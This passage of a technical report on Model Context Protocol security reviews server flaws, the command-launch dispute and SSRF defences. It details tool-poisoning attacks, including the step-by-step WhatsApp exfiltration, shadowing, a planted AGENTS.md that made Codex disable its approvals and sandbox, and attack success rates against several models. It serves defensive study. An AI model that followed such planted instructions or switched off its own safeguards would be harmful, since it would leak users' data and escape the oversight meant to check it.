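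Ananto and colleagues ran the servers they studied. They started with 13,875 entries in a public collection and kept Python and JavaScript projects with at least ten stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. Many projects failed to install or needed an account with an outside service. 417 servers ran at least one tool, and in 273 of those at least one tool completed a call successfully.

Their program, ToFu, infers the meaning of each tool's inputs from its description, then tries hostile values, usually for a minute per tool. If an input is a file path, for example, ToFu tries paths outside the permitted folder. A language model chooses which checks apply, but ordinary code determines whether the tool failed one. ToFu reported 508 suspected flaws. The researchers rejected 103 of them and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 flaws in 118 servers.

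| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | The tool returns hostile text without making it safe to display | 115 |
| Path traversal | The tool opens files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Log injection | An attacker can write false entries in the log | 58 |
| SSRF | The tool contacts forbidden addresses | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | The tool sends out data it should keep private | 5 |
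| Command injection | An input can run operating-system commands | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | The tool fails to delete a file | 1 |

The 118 servers are 43% of the 273 but only 28% of the 417 that ran a tool. More than two-thirds of the flaws are reflected output or log injection, which are usually less serious than the others. But during the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions that did not belong to it.

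ToFu found only seven SSRF flaws, a far smaller share than BlueRock's 36.7%. False alarms in BlueRock's figure probably explain part of the gap, but ToFu also missed some flaws. When the researchers turned on all its checks, it found five more in a single WordPress server. Servers that fetch data from outside services are also more likely to need an account, so the sample probably has too few of them, and the true share of servers with SSRF flaws remains unknown.

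Testing with harmless inputs can miss SSRF flaws. Another tool in the study, VIPER-MCP, flagged a possible SSRF flaw in the directus-mcp server, but its AI agent tried only an ordinary public address and didn't confirm it. ToFu found the flaw by trying hostile addresses.

OX Security surveyed where public MCP servers run and who controls them. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), which OX contributed, covers 15,465 servers listed in five registries. Many shared a host, leaving 5,095 separate hostnames. Of these, 15.6% were outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. Twenty-three hostnames (about 0.45%) used services that connect a personal computer to the internet, so their servers probably ran in people's homes. Another 2.3% no longer led anywhere. Six of those were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year, and the new owner would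 receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server.

OX did not test these servers for flaws, and being in Germany or Canada does not make a server dangerous. The expired domains are a more concrete problem, but there are only six. OX also notes that a remote server can run different code from the code in its public repository, so reviewing the repository may not reveal what the server does.

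Other researchers have found familiar web flaws in MCP servers for databases. Akamai reported an SQL injection in the server for Apache Doris, and missing authentication and exposed data in servers for Apache Pinot and Alibaba's database service. The Pinot flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.0. The NSA, a US intelligence agency, compares MCP with early web protocols, whose flexible, loosely specified design left much of the security to developers.

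Developers can also inherit flaws from the kits they build on. On 20 October, the MCP project published five security advisories for its official TypeScript kit. According to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), one flaw could send a client's response to a different client. To fix three of the five, developers had to change their own code or settings as well as update the kit. The flaws affected programs that communicate over HTTP, but not servers that only exchange text with a client on the same machine.

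### The dispute over servers started by a command

The command that starts a server on the same machine as the client creates a different problem. MCP's official development kits pass any command to the operating system without checking that it starts an MCP server. If it starts something else, the connection fails, but the command has already run. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical, systemic vulnerability in MCP itself.

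OX found several ways to get a malicious command into the settings. Some products accepted the command through a web page without a login. In the code editor Windsurf, a prompt injection could add it without a click from the user. Flowise, a tool for building agents, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but OX got around this by using an option of `npx`, one of the permitted programs. OX also submitted a harmless imitation of a malicious server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it. OX ran commands on six live platforms and obtained more than ten CVE numbers. The flaw in LiteLLM's connection test, CVE-2026-42271, works the same way.

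Anthropic, which created MCP, declined to change the protocol. It told OX that "this design does represent a secure default", according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a rival security product. The public knows this reply only through OX. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" was the only word Anthropic had explicitly put on the record.

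According to the security policy of the Model Context Protocol project, a local server is a program that the user has chosen to run, so a malicious one can already run code on the machine. The kit is not a sandbox and does not try to protect client and server from each other. The project still treats a problem as a vulnerability if an attacker can reach the same code remotely or use it to escape from a sandbox. The makers of LangChain, FastMCP and Cursor gave OX similar answers. Cursor's answer was that the user has to approve changes to the settings.

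Anthropic's position is reasonable for a program on someone's own computer. The client can't check that a command starts a real MCP server before running it, because the server can't respond until it is running. If a product lets strangers or a model write the command, that is the mistake of the product's developers. But so many developers have made this mistake that a safer default would be worthwhile.

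OX proposed four changes, and Anthropic declined them all:

- Run only commands that a manifest, a file prepared in advance, describes.
- Block high-risk programs by default.
- Make developers turn on a "dangerous mode" before a program can build commands from changing inputs.
- Have marketplaces require a security manifest signed by a verified developer.

The Flowise case counts against Anthropic, because Flowise's developers filtered commands as they were supposed to and still failed. It also counts against OX's second proposal, because a filter that permits `npx` or Python permits almost anything. The "dangerous mode" would be the easiest to add. A careless developer could still turn it on, but the risk would be hard to overlook. Anthropic instead added a warning to its security documentation to use such servers with caution.

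OX's figures make the problem look larger than its evidence supports. It found 7,374 servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, but only estimated that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable. The 150 million downloads also don't mean 150 million installations.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a client to show the user the whole command and get explicit approval before installing a local server with one click. It also recommends that the client run the server in a sandbox with few privileges. The sandbox is more dependable than the approval step, since many users will approve a command they don't understand.

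### Stopping forged requests

To prevent SSRF, a server should look up a hostname once, check the resulting IP address and connect to that exact address. This defeats DNS rebinding, because there is no second lookup for the attacker to answer differently. The server must repeat the check for every redirect or refuse redirects.

Developers should use an established library to check IP addresses. The Model Context Protocol project warns that attackers can write addresses in unusual forms, such as octal numbers, which home-made checks often miss. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) describes an SSRF flaw in the functions that mcp-fetch-server uses to check addresses. The flaw was disclosed on 2 December and has a severity score of 9.2. Version 1.2.0 fixes it, and nobody is known to have exploited it.

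An allowlist, which permits only named destinations, is stricter. It suits a tool like JPMorgan's documentation search, which needs only a few sites, but it would make a general web-browsing tool useless. It also has to apply to redirects, because a permitted site may have an open redirect.

Operators can route all of an MCP server's outgoing requests through an egress proxy, a separate program that can block internal addresses even if the server's own check fails. The proxy must allow requests to internal services that the server legitimately uses, so an attacker can still target those.

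Blocking the metadata service protects the credentials that attackers most often look for there. If the server needs that service, the operator can use Amazon's newer version, which requires a token that the caller must request in a particular way. Most simple fetching tools can't do this. The operator should also give the machine only the cloud permissions that the MCP server needs, so that stolen credentials allow an attacker less access. But a database tool still has to hold a database password, and attackers can use SSRF to reach internal services that require no credentials.

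The official MCP advice on SSRF mainly covers clients, because a malicious server can give a client an internal address during login. Mohiuddin, writing as Anas Mohiuddin Syed, has proposed rules for servers in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026). The rules would require servers to treat every argument as untrusted and to check the resolved IP address at the moment they connect. By default, servers should not follow redirects, and the operating system or container should limit their outgoing traffic. File tools should have access only to the folders they need, and servers should log tool calls.

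Syed's proposal is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. The IETF lists it as an individual submission, not the work of an IETF group, so nobody has to follow it. It was due to expire on 3 December 2026. Syed tested his scanner for these flaws only on servers built to contain them. He also overstates the gap when he writes that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements, since the specification forbids servers from passing on users' login tokens. His SSRF rules are still sound and would have prevented the flaw in Google's toolbox.

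## MCP tools: descriptions that give the model orders

In tool poisoning, a dishonest supplier puts instructions to the model in a tool's description. Unlike forged requests, this attack doesn't depend on a flaw in an MCP server. It can work even if the tool's code is harmless and the model never calls the tool.

A poisoned description can change how a model uses another supplier's tools. Ordinary data centres have no close equivalent, because a program doesn't read the manuals of the libraries it uses. A false statement in one manual can mislead a programmer, but it can't change how the program uses a different library. The attack resembles fraud more than hacking, like a letter from one supplier telling an accounts clerk that another supplier has a new bank account.

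Each MCP server has its own client, but the tool descriptions from all the servers go into the same model's input. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that a malicious server needs no connection to the others because the model can relay its messages and act for it. Applications usually ask for approval only when the model calls a tool, but the instructions in the malicious server's descriptions reach the model before then.

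The instructions can also take effect only after a trigger. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a tool description that makes the model forward the whole conversation to the attacker once the user types a chosen phrase, such as "thank you". An attacker could instead choose a trigger that indicates valuable data, such as text in the format of an API key.

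### Four variants

The name "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for AI agents. The company's first demonstration used a tool that adds two numbers, connected to the coding agent Cursor. The tool's description contained hidden instructions to read the user's private SSH key and a settings file that often holds credentials for other MCP servers. The model passed both to the tool in an extra input labelled as a side note. The instructions also told the model to distract the user with a detailed explanation of how addition works.

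In a rug pull, the supplier changes the description after the user has approved the tool. The operator of a remote server can do this at any time. It can also happen with local servers, because the command that starts one may fetch the newest version at every launch. The user may then be running different code from the code they inspected.

Shadowing means using one tool's description to change how the model uses another tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server that offered an addition tool. According to the addition tool's description, all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons, with the real recipient named in the body. Cursor then sent every email to that address, even when the user had specified someone else.

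Instructions can also arrive in a tool's output. The tool's supplier may be honest, because many tools return text that strangers wrote. In June 2026 the firm Tenet Security demonstrated this with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running programs. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet needed only a public Sentry credential to plant a fake report. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the error, the agent ran the attacker's code with the developer's permissions, even when told to ignore such text. Tenet points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that an agent has no way to check whether a real crash produced a report. In blind prompt injection, the attacker exploits the same weakness without seeing the agent's reply. A2A's agent cards can also carry a stranger's text to the model.

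The variants need different defences. For example, an application could freeze each description when the user approves it, but this would stop only some of the variants.

| Variant | Where the instructions are | Would freezing the description stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | In the tool's description from the start | No |
| Rug pull | In a later version of an approved description | Yes |
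| Shadowing | In one tool's description, about another tool | Only if the attacker added them after approval |
| Poisoned output | In the text a tool returns | No |

### How the WhatsApp attack worked

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined a rug pull with shadowing. The attack went like this:

1. A user connects an AI application to a genuine WhatsApp server, which can list chats and send messages, and to a second server, which offers a random fact of the day.
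2. The user approves the fact tool. At this point its description is one harmless sentence.
3. The next time the application launches the second server, the server returns a new description under the same tool name. The application passes it to the model without alerting the user.
4. The new description contains false rules for using WhatsApp. Every message must supposedly go through a relay number, which belongs to the attacker, and must include the chats that the model has already listed, as proof of the user's identity. The rules also require a long run of spaces before the chats, and forbid the model to mention any of this.
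5. The user asks the assistant to send someone a greeting. The model calls the genuine sending tool, but with the attacker's number and the copied chats.
6. The application asks the user to approve the message. The user sees a phone number and the word "Hi", and approves.
7. WhatsApp delivers the message to the attacker.

WhatsApp's encryption was no obstacle, because it protects a message from everyone except the recipient, and the recipient was the attacker.

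The user gave approval twice without seeing the instructions. The first approval was for a description that the server later replaced, and the second was for a trusted tool from a trusted server. The application did not ask for approval to run the fact tool, because the model never called it. The message also looked innocent in the confirmation window, which showed a bare phone number that few people could check from memory. The spaces had pushed the copied chats off the right-hand side, and there was no visible scroll bar. In the earlier demonstration with the addition tool, Cursor's window hid the stolen SSH key completely, even in its extended view.

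A better window, showing the contact's name and the whole message, would have exposed this attack. But Invariant Labs notes that an attacker can also instruct the model to encode stolen data, and a user can't be expected to recognise a key in a string of random-looking characters.

The attack required the user to install the attacker's server, and it could leak only chats that the model had already retrieved. Two days later, a second experiment by Invariant Labs removed the need to install the server. The attacker needed only the victim's phone number, and sent a WhatsApp message containing the instructions. When the agent listed the user's chats, the message became part of the tool's output.

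The wording from the first experiment failed there. The researchers rewrote the start of the message to look like the end of a record in the WhatsApp server's reply, so that the rest seemed to come from outside the message. The agent then sent the attacker the user's contacts. Invariant Labs suggests that poisoned output may be harder to exploit because developers train models to give tool output less authority than tool descriptions. If so, that training did not prevent this attack.

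### Twelve kinds of malicious server

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, tested a wider range of attacks in real applications. They sort the attacks into 12 types by the part of the server the attacker uses. Three involve the server as a whole: its name and description, the settings for launching or reaching it, and the code it runs at start-up. The other nine involve tampering with the description, code or output of the server's tools, resources (data such as files and logs) or prompts (ready-made requests that the user can select).

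Some of these attacks are subtle. A restaurant-booking tool can request health information, supposedly to avoid allergic reactions. Another tool's description can require the model to send that tool the output of every other tool for a "security check". A server can also call itself `official-paypal-server` so that the model may choose it over PayPal's real server, `paypal-mcp-server`.

The researchers built one malicious server for each type. They tested most of them in Claude Desktop, Cursor and a small application made with the fast-agent framework, using GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They made 15 attempts with each combination of application and model, always in a new conversation. The table gives average success rates for the nine types.

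| What the server offers | Poisoned description | Malicious code | Poisoned output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Resources | 66.7% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Prompts | Not measured, since the target is the user | 100% | From 0% to 100%, depending on application and model |

A misleading server name succeeded in 94% of attempts, and malicious launch settings and start-up code always succeeded. The perfect scores for code are unsurprising, because the user had installed a malicious program that ran without restrictions. A malicious npm package would succeed just as often. The scores for descriptions and output are more informative, because the model could have refused. However, each score comes from a single server, and different wording might have raised or lowered it.

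The application made a large difference for some models. GPT-4o followed the poisoned tool description every time in fast-agent and never in Cursor. When Zhao and colleagues gave fast-agent Cursor's standing instructions to the model, the success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%, or one attempt in 15. Testing only GPT-4o would have missed that the attack still worked in Cursor every time on Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, and in 93.3% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

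How an application passes text to the model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 followed instructions in a resource's contents in every attempt in Claude Desktop, which supplies the contents as a text file, but in only 13.3% of attempts in fast-agent, which adds them directly to the user's input.

Newer models have since replaced all five, so these rates should not be applied to current agents.

### What the scanners missed

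Zhao and colleagues also wrote a program that assembles malicious servers from a stock of parts. With ten tools and ten resources, and at least one of each in every server, it can produce

(2^10 − 1) × (2^10 − 1) = 1,046,529

different servers. A list of known bad servers would be useless against that, although a scanner that recognised one of the malicious parts would catch every server containing it.

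The researchers generated 120 servers, ten for each type of attack, and tested two popular scanners on them. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan flagged four of the 120, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It mainly checks descriptions and how data moves between tools, so it does little to detect other attacks. It also has to launch a server to scan it, so malicious start-up code can run before the scan.

Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model to read the server's code and settings. It was good at detecting malicious code and launch commands but much worse at detecting misleading text in descriptions and output. Ordinary code scanners are also least suited to detecting such text. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about 50 cents, and results varied between runs.

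### An instruction file that installed a tool server

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported an attack that combined a planted text file with a malicious tool server. The company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing `function-color`, a known malicious npm package. The order to install it came from a file named `AGENTS.md` in the Downloads folder. Developers put files with this name in their projects to give coding agents instructions, such as how to run tests, and agents read them automatically.

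In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, the security engineer Marc David (2026) describes a file written for OpenAI's Codex that looked like dull engineering guidelines. A section near the end made Codex add an entry to its own settings for a "project tools" server, whose launch command installed a malicious package. The command used `launchctl`, a macOS program for starting jobs, which kept the installation outside Codex's control. The file also told Codex to open a second session with approvals and the sandbox switched off. Those settings apply to every project on the computer, so every later session would run the attacker's command.

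Forever Security's researchers tested the file, and Codex ran the malware or a harmless substitute in more than 90% of attempts. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most of these tests used the substitute, which opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The file's length, 13 KB, seems to have helped the attack succeed, since Codex refused a short request to install the package.

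They then wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code. It asked the agent to save a setting that sent its traffic through a supposed company gateway, which the attacker controlled, so the attacker would receive the user's login token with each request. The attack worked about 50% of the time. The researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool, but the two percentages come from different attacks and can't be used to rank the products. They show that agents in use in late 2026 still followed planted instructions often enough to be worth attacking.

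It is unclear how the file got onto the customer's computer. Forever Security showed that a web page can save such a file without a click. According to David, the news site BleepingComputer confirmed this and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save the file by default and display a download notice, while Brave asks first. The damage to that computer is also hard to judge, because the package belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows, but `launchctl` exists only on Apple's systems.

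The attack works only if someone starts an agent in the Downloads folder, and Codex follows the file only if the user has worked there before. Forever Security therefore overstates the case when it writes that nobody has to make a mistake. Still, running an agent in Downloads may be common, since about half of the company's customers run a coding agent there, according to its own data.

The company also believes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents followed their instruction files as designed. But operating systems already label files from the internet, and the agents could be redesigned to refuse instructions from files with that label. They could also leave changes to their own settings to ordinary code that always asks the user first.

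Some malicious text files work without a model. Google Cloud describes a settings file for a coding tool, planted in a supposed coding challenge, that was designed to download and run code when someone opened the project folder. Security engines failed to detect it for several days after someone submitted it to the scanning site VirusTotal.

### Fixing descriptions and reviewing servers

Invariant Labs recommends pinning tools. When the user approves a tool, the application stores a hash of its description and blocks the tool if the hash later changes. The hash should also cover the tool's name and inputs, because the model reads those too. Pinning would have stopped the WhatsApp attack at step 3.

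Pinning doesn't protect against a description that was already malicious when the user approved it, or against malicious output from a tool. A remote server can also change a tool's code without changing its description. Honest suppliers update their descriptions too, so users will see warnings about harmless changes and may start to accept every change. An application can make changes easier to review by showing exactly which words are different.

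Registries can review servers before people install them, but OX Security's test of MCP marketplaces showed that current checks are weak. Zhao and colleagues recommend that registries examine both code and text, check that a server's behavior matches its description, and keep monitoring it after publication. Cost is a poor reason to skip this. There were about 16,000 public MCP servers in August 2025, and scanning them all once with AI-Infra-Guard would have cost about $8,000 in total. The scans would take 111 days one after another, but a registry could run many at once.

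Passing review is still weak evidence that a server is safe. The scanner missed many of the misleading texts, and an attacker can wait until after the review to add them. The registry would need to scan every new version, and it can't check what a remote server sends to a particular user.

### Permissions for each server

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) borrows an idea from Android phones, where each app has to declare which parts of the phone it wants to use. Each MCP server has a list of the files, network addresses and secrets it may use. A separate program runs the server and blocks access to anything else, so the server needs no changes.

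One example is a fake Google Maps server whose code secretly replaces Google's address with an attacker's. If the list permits only Google's address, the connection to the attacker's address fails. Ordinary code outside the model enforces this limit, so the model can't override it.

Writing lists by hand for thousands of servers would be tedious, so the researchers generated them automatically from source code. They collected 296 popular servers and sent the lists for 96 of them to the developers. The developers who replied judged 80.9% of the lists correct without changes. Mistakes in a list can leave a security gap or break the tool, depending on whether the list permits too much or too little. In tests with several malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the threats and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

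AgentBound would probably not have stopped the WhatsApp attack. The fact server needed no file or network access to the victim's data, because the model followed the instructions in the server's tool description. The WhatsApp server connected only to WhatsApp, which its permission list would allow. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control can't prevent the misuse of a permitted action, and they exclude attacks that only change a model's reasoning or answers. Invariant Labs likewise considers sandboxing irrelevant to its attack. Permissions are still useful because they would confine the malicious code that succeeded every time in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

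### Separating data, strangers' text and ways out

To steal data through an agent, an attacker generally needs three things in the same session: private data the model can read, text from the attacker, and a way to send data out. In the WhatsApp attack, these were the chats, the fact tool's description and the sending tool.

This defence doesn't depend on recognising malicious text, so it is more reliable than a scanner. A company could let one agent read customer records but give it no tools from outside suppliers and no way to contact anyone. A second agent could browse the web without access to those records. If the second agent passes text to the first, however, it may pass on an attacker's instructions too.

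In Invariant Labs' second experiment, a single WhatsApp server holds private chats, receives strangers' messages and can send replies. An assistant needs all three to answer messages, so avoiding the combination makes it less useful. As a compromise, ordinary code could fix the recipient before the model reads any chats. The model could then draft a reply to the right person but couldn't redirect it. Malicious instructions could still change what the reply says, or put one friend's messages into a reply to another.

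This separation does little against sabotage, because an agent that can delete files can do harm without sending anything out.

### Human approval and text filters

Approval works best when requests are rare and easy to understand, such as "Send this message to a number that isn't in your contacts?" An agent may make dozens of tool calls in one job, and a user who has approved 50 harmless ones is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Asking less often helps, but then the developer has to decide in advance which calls are dangerous. The application must also stop the agent from turning approval off. The instructions in the planted file were meant to make the agent do this by starting a second Codex session.

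Filters look for suspicious text in descriptions and output before the model reads them. Warnings in the model's standing instructions have a similar purpose. Both can stop many attacks, but an attacker may get past them by rewording the malicious instructions. In the WhatsApp experiment, the researchers only had to change how the message began. The planted file succeeded because it was long and dull.

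A low success rate can be misleading too. Cursor's instructions reduced the attack on GPT-4o in fast-agent to one success in 15 attempts. But the model reads a poisoned description again in every conversation. If each conversation carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one success in ten conversations is

1 − (14/15)^10 ≈ 50%.

With a thousand users, the attacker could expect about 67 successes in the first conversation alone. A file permission has the same effect no matter how often someone makes a request or how they phrase it.

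## MCP authorisation: the July 2026 revision of the protocol

File and network permissions can confine an MCP server, but they don't determine whose documents a request may open. A server that holds many people's data must check which user an agent is acting for and what that user has allowed. MCP has had rules for this, called authorisation, since early 2025. On 28 July 2026 the project published a major revision of the protocol, and critics argue that the revision leaves too much of the security work to developers.

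### How an agent gets a user's authority

Suppose Priya wants her desktop assistant to read her documents in an online file store that has an MCP server. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, uses the same example. If she gave the assistant her password, it could do everything she can do there until she changed the password. OAuth is a widely used standard for granting narrower access. It adds an authorisation server, which logs Priya in and issues tokens. The file store may run this server itself or rely on her employer's.

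Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps, which in outline are:

1. The assistant sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the assistant where to find the authorisation server.
2. The assistant opens the authorisation server's page in Priya's browser. The link names the assistant, the permissions it wants and the MCP server it wants to use.
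3. Priya logs in and agrees. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the assistant with a code.
4. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token. It must also prove that it started the login, so a thief who has only the code can't use it.
5. The assistant attaches the token to every request it sends to the MCP server.

An access token works for whoever holds it. Its scopes are the actions it permits, such as `files:read`, and its audience is the service it is meant for. If the assistant later tries to change a file, the MCP server refuses the request and names the missing scope, `files:write`. The assistant then asks Priya to approve a new token that covers both scopes.

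These rules apply only to servers that the client reaches over the web. A local server takes its credentials from the settings of the computer it runs on.

### The confused deputy

Some MCP servers stand between AI applications and another company's service. Suppose one gives many applications access to an online calendar. The calendar company knows the MCP server by a single fixed ID, whichever application is calling, while any application can register itself with the MCP server. The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance describes how an attacker can exploit this combination:

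1. Priya connects her assistant and approves access on the calendar company's page. The company saves a cookie in her browser recording that she has approved the MCP server.
2. The attacker registers a fake application with the MCP server and gives their own web address as the place to send login codes.
3. The attacker sends Priya a link that starts a login for the fake application, and she clicks it.
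4. The calendar company finds the cookie and skips its consent page.
5. The MCP server creates a login code for the fake application and sends it to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and reads Priya's calendar.

Priya approved the MCP server but not the fake application, and the calendar company can't tell the two apart. The specification therefore requires a server like this one to get the user's consent itself for each application before it passes the login on. The consent page must name the application and show where the code will go. This doesn't protect a user who approves without reading the page.

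### Passing a token on

Suppose an MCP server for expenses lets employees file claims of up to £500. An assistant sends it a token issued for the company's accounting system, and the MCP server forwards the token unchanged. The claim goes through, but the assistant can also use the token directly on the accounting system, where the £500 limit may not exist, and so can anyone who finds the token in the MCP server's logs. The accounting system's logs may also attribute the claim to the wrong program, which makes an investigation harder.

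Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an MCP server to reject any token that was not issued for it and to get a separate token for each service it calls. The check also has to fail safely, unlike the one in LiteLLM that gave full access to anyone with an invalid token.

### What earlier versions required

Most of these rules are older than the July revision. The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol already required anyone who implemented authorisation to use OAuth 2.1, the current draft of the standard. From June 2025, clients had to name the server that each token was for. But authorisation itself was optional, and still is. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a Censys scan that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April, though that count does not show how many lacked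 a login.

Earlier versions also relied on sessions. A client and server began with a handshake, and the server could then issue an identifier for the client to send with each later request. Anyone who stole the identifier might be able to impersonate the user. Servers could also send requests to the client, including requests for the client's model to generate text, which MCP calls sampling. Maloyan and Namiot (January 2026) argued in *Breaking the Protocol* that sampling allowed prompt injection because nothing authenticated where the requests came from. They also found that the protocol's design let servers claim any permissions and let trust spread from one connected server to another.

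### What changed in July

| Area | Before | In the July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Handshake, then often a session | Each request stands alone |
| Data kept between calls | Server could tie it to the session | Server issues a handle, such as a shopping-cart number, and the model passes it back |
| Questions from the server | Server sent its own request to the client | Server replies that it needs an answer, and the client repeats the call with the answer |
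| Long-running tasks | Experimental part of the protocol | Separate extension |
| Removing features | No formal policy | At least 12 months' notice |

The main reason for these changes was scale. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that a remote server with sessions had to either send each client back to the same machine or share session records among all its machines. Now any machine can answer any request. The maintainers also prefer handles to hidden session data because the model can see a handle and pass it from one tool to another.

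The changes to authorisation itself are smaller. A client may deal with many authorisation servers, and an attacker who runs one of them may trick it into handing over an authorisation code from an honest one. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to check which server issued a code if the reply includes that information. Authorisation servers should include it but don't have to, so the check doesn't protect users of an honest server that leaves it out.

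The revision also discourages automatic registration, which the fake calendar application used. Instead, a client identifies itself with the web address of a file that describes it, so an impostor would have to control the real client's domain. This protection is weaker for programs on a user's own computer, because nothing in the file proves which local program is waiting for the code. The consent page is still needed, because an attacker can publish a file on their own domain.

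MCP Apps, now an official extension, lets a server supply an interactive panel, such as a form or dashboard, for the AI application to display. According to the project, as reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, tools declare their page templates in advance so the application can review them before they run. A click in the panel goes through the same consent process as any other tool call.

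The notice period gives developers time to adapt, but it also keeps old features in use. Sampling and automatic registration will work until at least July 2027. The new version removes sessions, but a server that runs an older version still has the same risk of session theft.

### Have the duties moved to developers?

Kale, who builds agent systems that connect to companies' tools through MCP, argues that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines that run agents. His main example is the handle, which a malicious instruction in a support ticket could make a model reveal. The attacker could then use the handle to reach someone else's data.

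To address this, the project's security guidance states that servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and should store each handle with the user ID from a verified token. A stolen handle is then useless to anyone logged in as someone else, so Kale's stolen credential is a danger mainly on servers that ignore this guidance or have no login. He is right, though, that a session identifier travelled in a part of the request that the model didn't need to see, while a handle is part of the model's input, so a prompt injection can instruct the model to reveal it. Checking the user ID also doesn't help if the attacker steers Priya's own agent, which has both her handle and her token.

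The new way of asking questions creates a similar duty. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, gives the example of a tool that asks before deleting three files. The server may send the client a record of its progress, which the client returns with the user's answer. If the record is unprotected, a malicious client can change "step 1" to "step 2" and substitute another file. The server then deletes that file as if the user had agreed.

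Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) tells servers to treat the returned record as if an attacker had written it. If the record affects access or what the server does, the server must protect it against changes, for example with an HMAC. The official Python kit seals and checks the record automatically, according to the protocol's *request_state* page, but the TypeScript kit leaves protection off unless the developer adds it, according to its beta documentation. The maintainers could remove much of this work for developers by making the TypeScript kit protect the record automatically too.

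Long-running tasks are the best evidence for Kale's argument. When a server starts a long job, it gives the client a task ID for retrieving the result later. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol required servers with a login to tie each task to the user who started it. The security company Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026) reports that the proposal for the new extension also required a permission check on every task request, but that the published text omits this requirement. If a server does only what the extension requires, someone who obtains a task ID may therefore be able to read the task's result, provide input to the task or cancel it.

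The core specification tells servers to ensure that no data reaches unauthorised parties. Mindgard replies that this passage is about checking a token's audience, and that a server can do that correctly and still show one logged-in user another's task. The passage could be read more broadly, but developers shouldn't have to depend on that reading. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* also allows a server to use the task ID as a bearer token, which gives access to anyone who has it. This is hard to reconcile with the project's own guidance on handles. *Tasks* also requires the client to copy the ID into a header for routing, where proxies may log it.

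The Model Context Protocol proposal explains that the maintainers relied on the ID because some servers can't identify their callers and, without sessions, may have no other defence. The maintainers therefore removed the function that listed tasks, which could have exposed other people's IDs. Relying on the ID is sensible for servers without a login, but it doesn't justify dropping the check for servers that have one. Mindgard thinks the check was left out by accident and has told the maintainers.

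### Denial of service and injection

In *The New MCP Specification*, written for the security company Akamai in June 2026, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri assess the release candidate. They credit the revision with ending session hijacking at the protocol level, limiting unexpected requests from servers and forcing a move to strict OAuth 2.1. The last claim overstates the change, because authorisation is still optional and the OAuth 2.1 requirement dates from 2025.

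Their warning about denial of service concerns tasks. Starting a task takes the client almost no effort but may require a lot of computing from the server, and an attacker can disconnect while the server keeps working. The extension partly addresses this by letting only the server decide whether a call becomes a task, whereas in the November version the client could ask for one. But the new text omits the earlier advice to limit how many tasks each user can run and how long they last. A task may have no expiry date, and a server doesn't have to stop work when the client cancels. Any web service that accepts large jobs has the same problem, and the usual remedy is a quota for each user.

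The injection risk comes from MCP Apps. An attacker saves a malicious script through a tool, perhaps in a customer's name or a comment, and the script runs when another user's panel displays that text. This is called stored cross-site scripting. The specification requires a sandbox, which should keep the script from taking over the AI application, but Zavodchik and colleagues point out that the script can still read what the panel shows and ask the user for a password. Reviewing templates in advance doesn't prevent this, because the script arrives later with the data. The server has to make text safe before displaying it, and failing to do so was the most common flaw in the servers ToFu tested.

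They also warn about two new headers that name the method and tool in each request, so that a gateway can decide what to allow without reading the body. An attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body. The specification defines an error for such a mismatch, so the attack works only if the server fails to compare the two.

### The same tokens, a different caller

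Ordinary web services use the same OAuth tokens as MCP servers and have the same flaws. Akamai lists MCP servers that fail to check whether a user may access a particular record, a mistake long familiar from other APIs. But a programmer chooses an ordinary application's calls in advance, whereas text written by a stranger can change which calls an agent makes.

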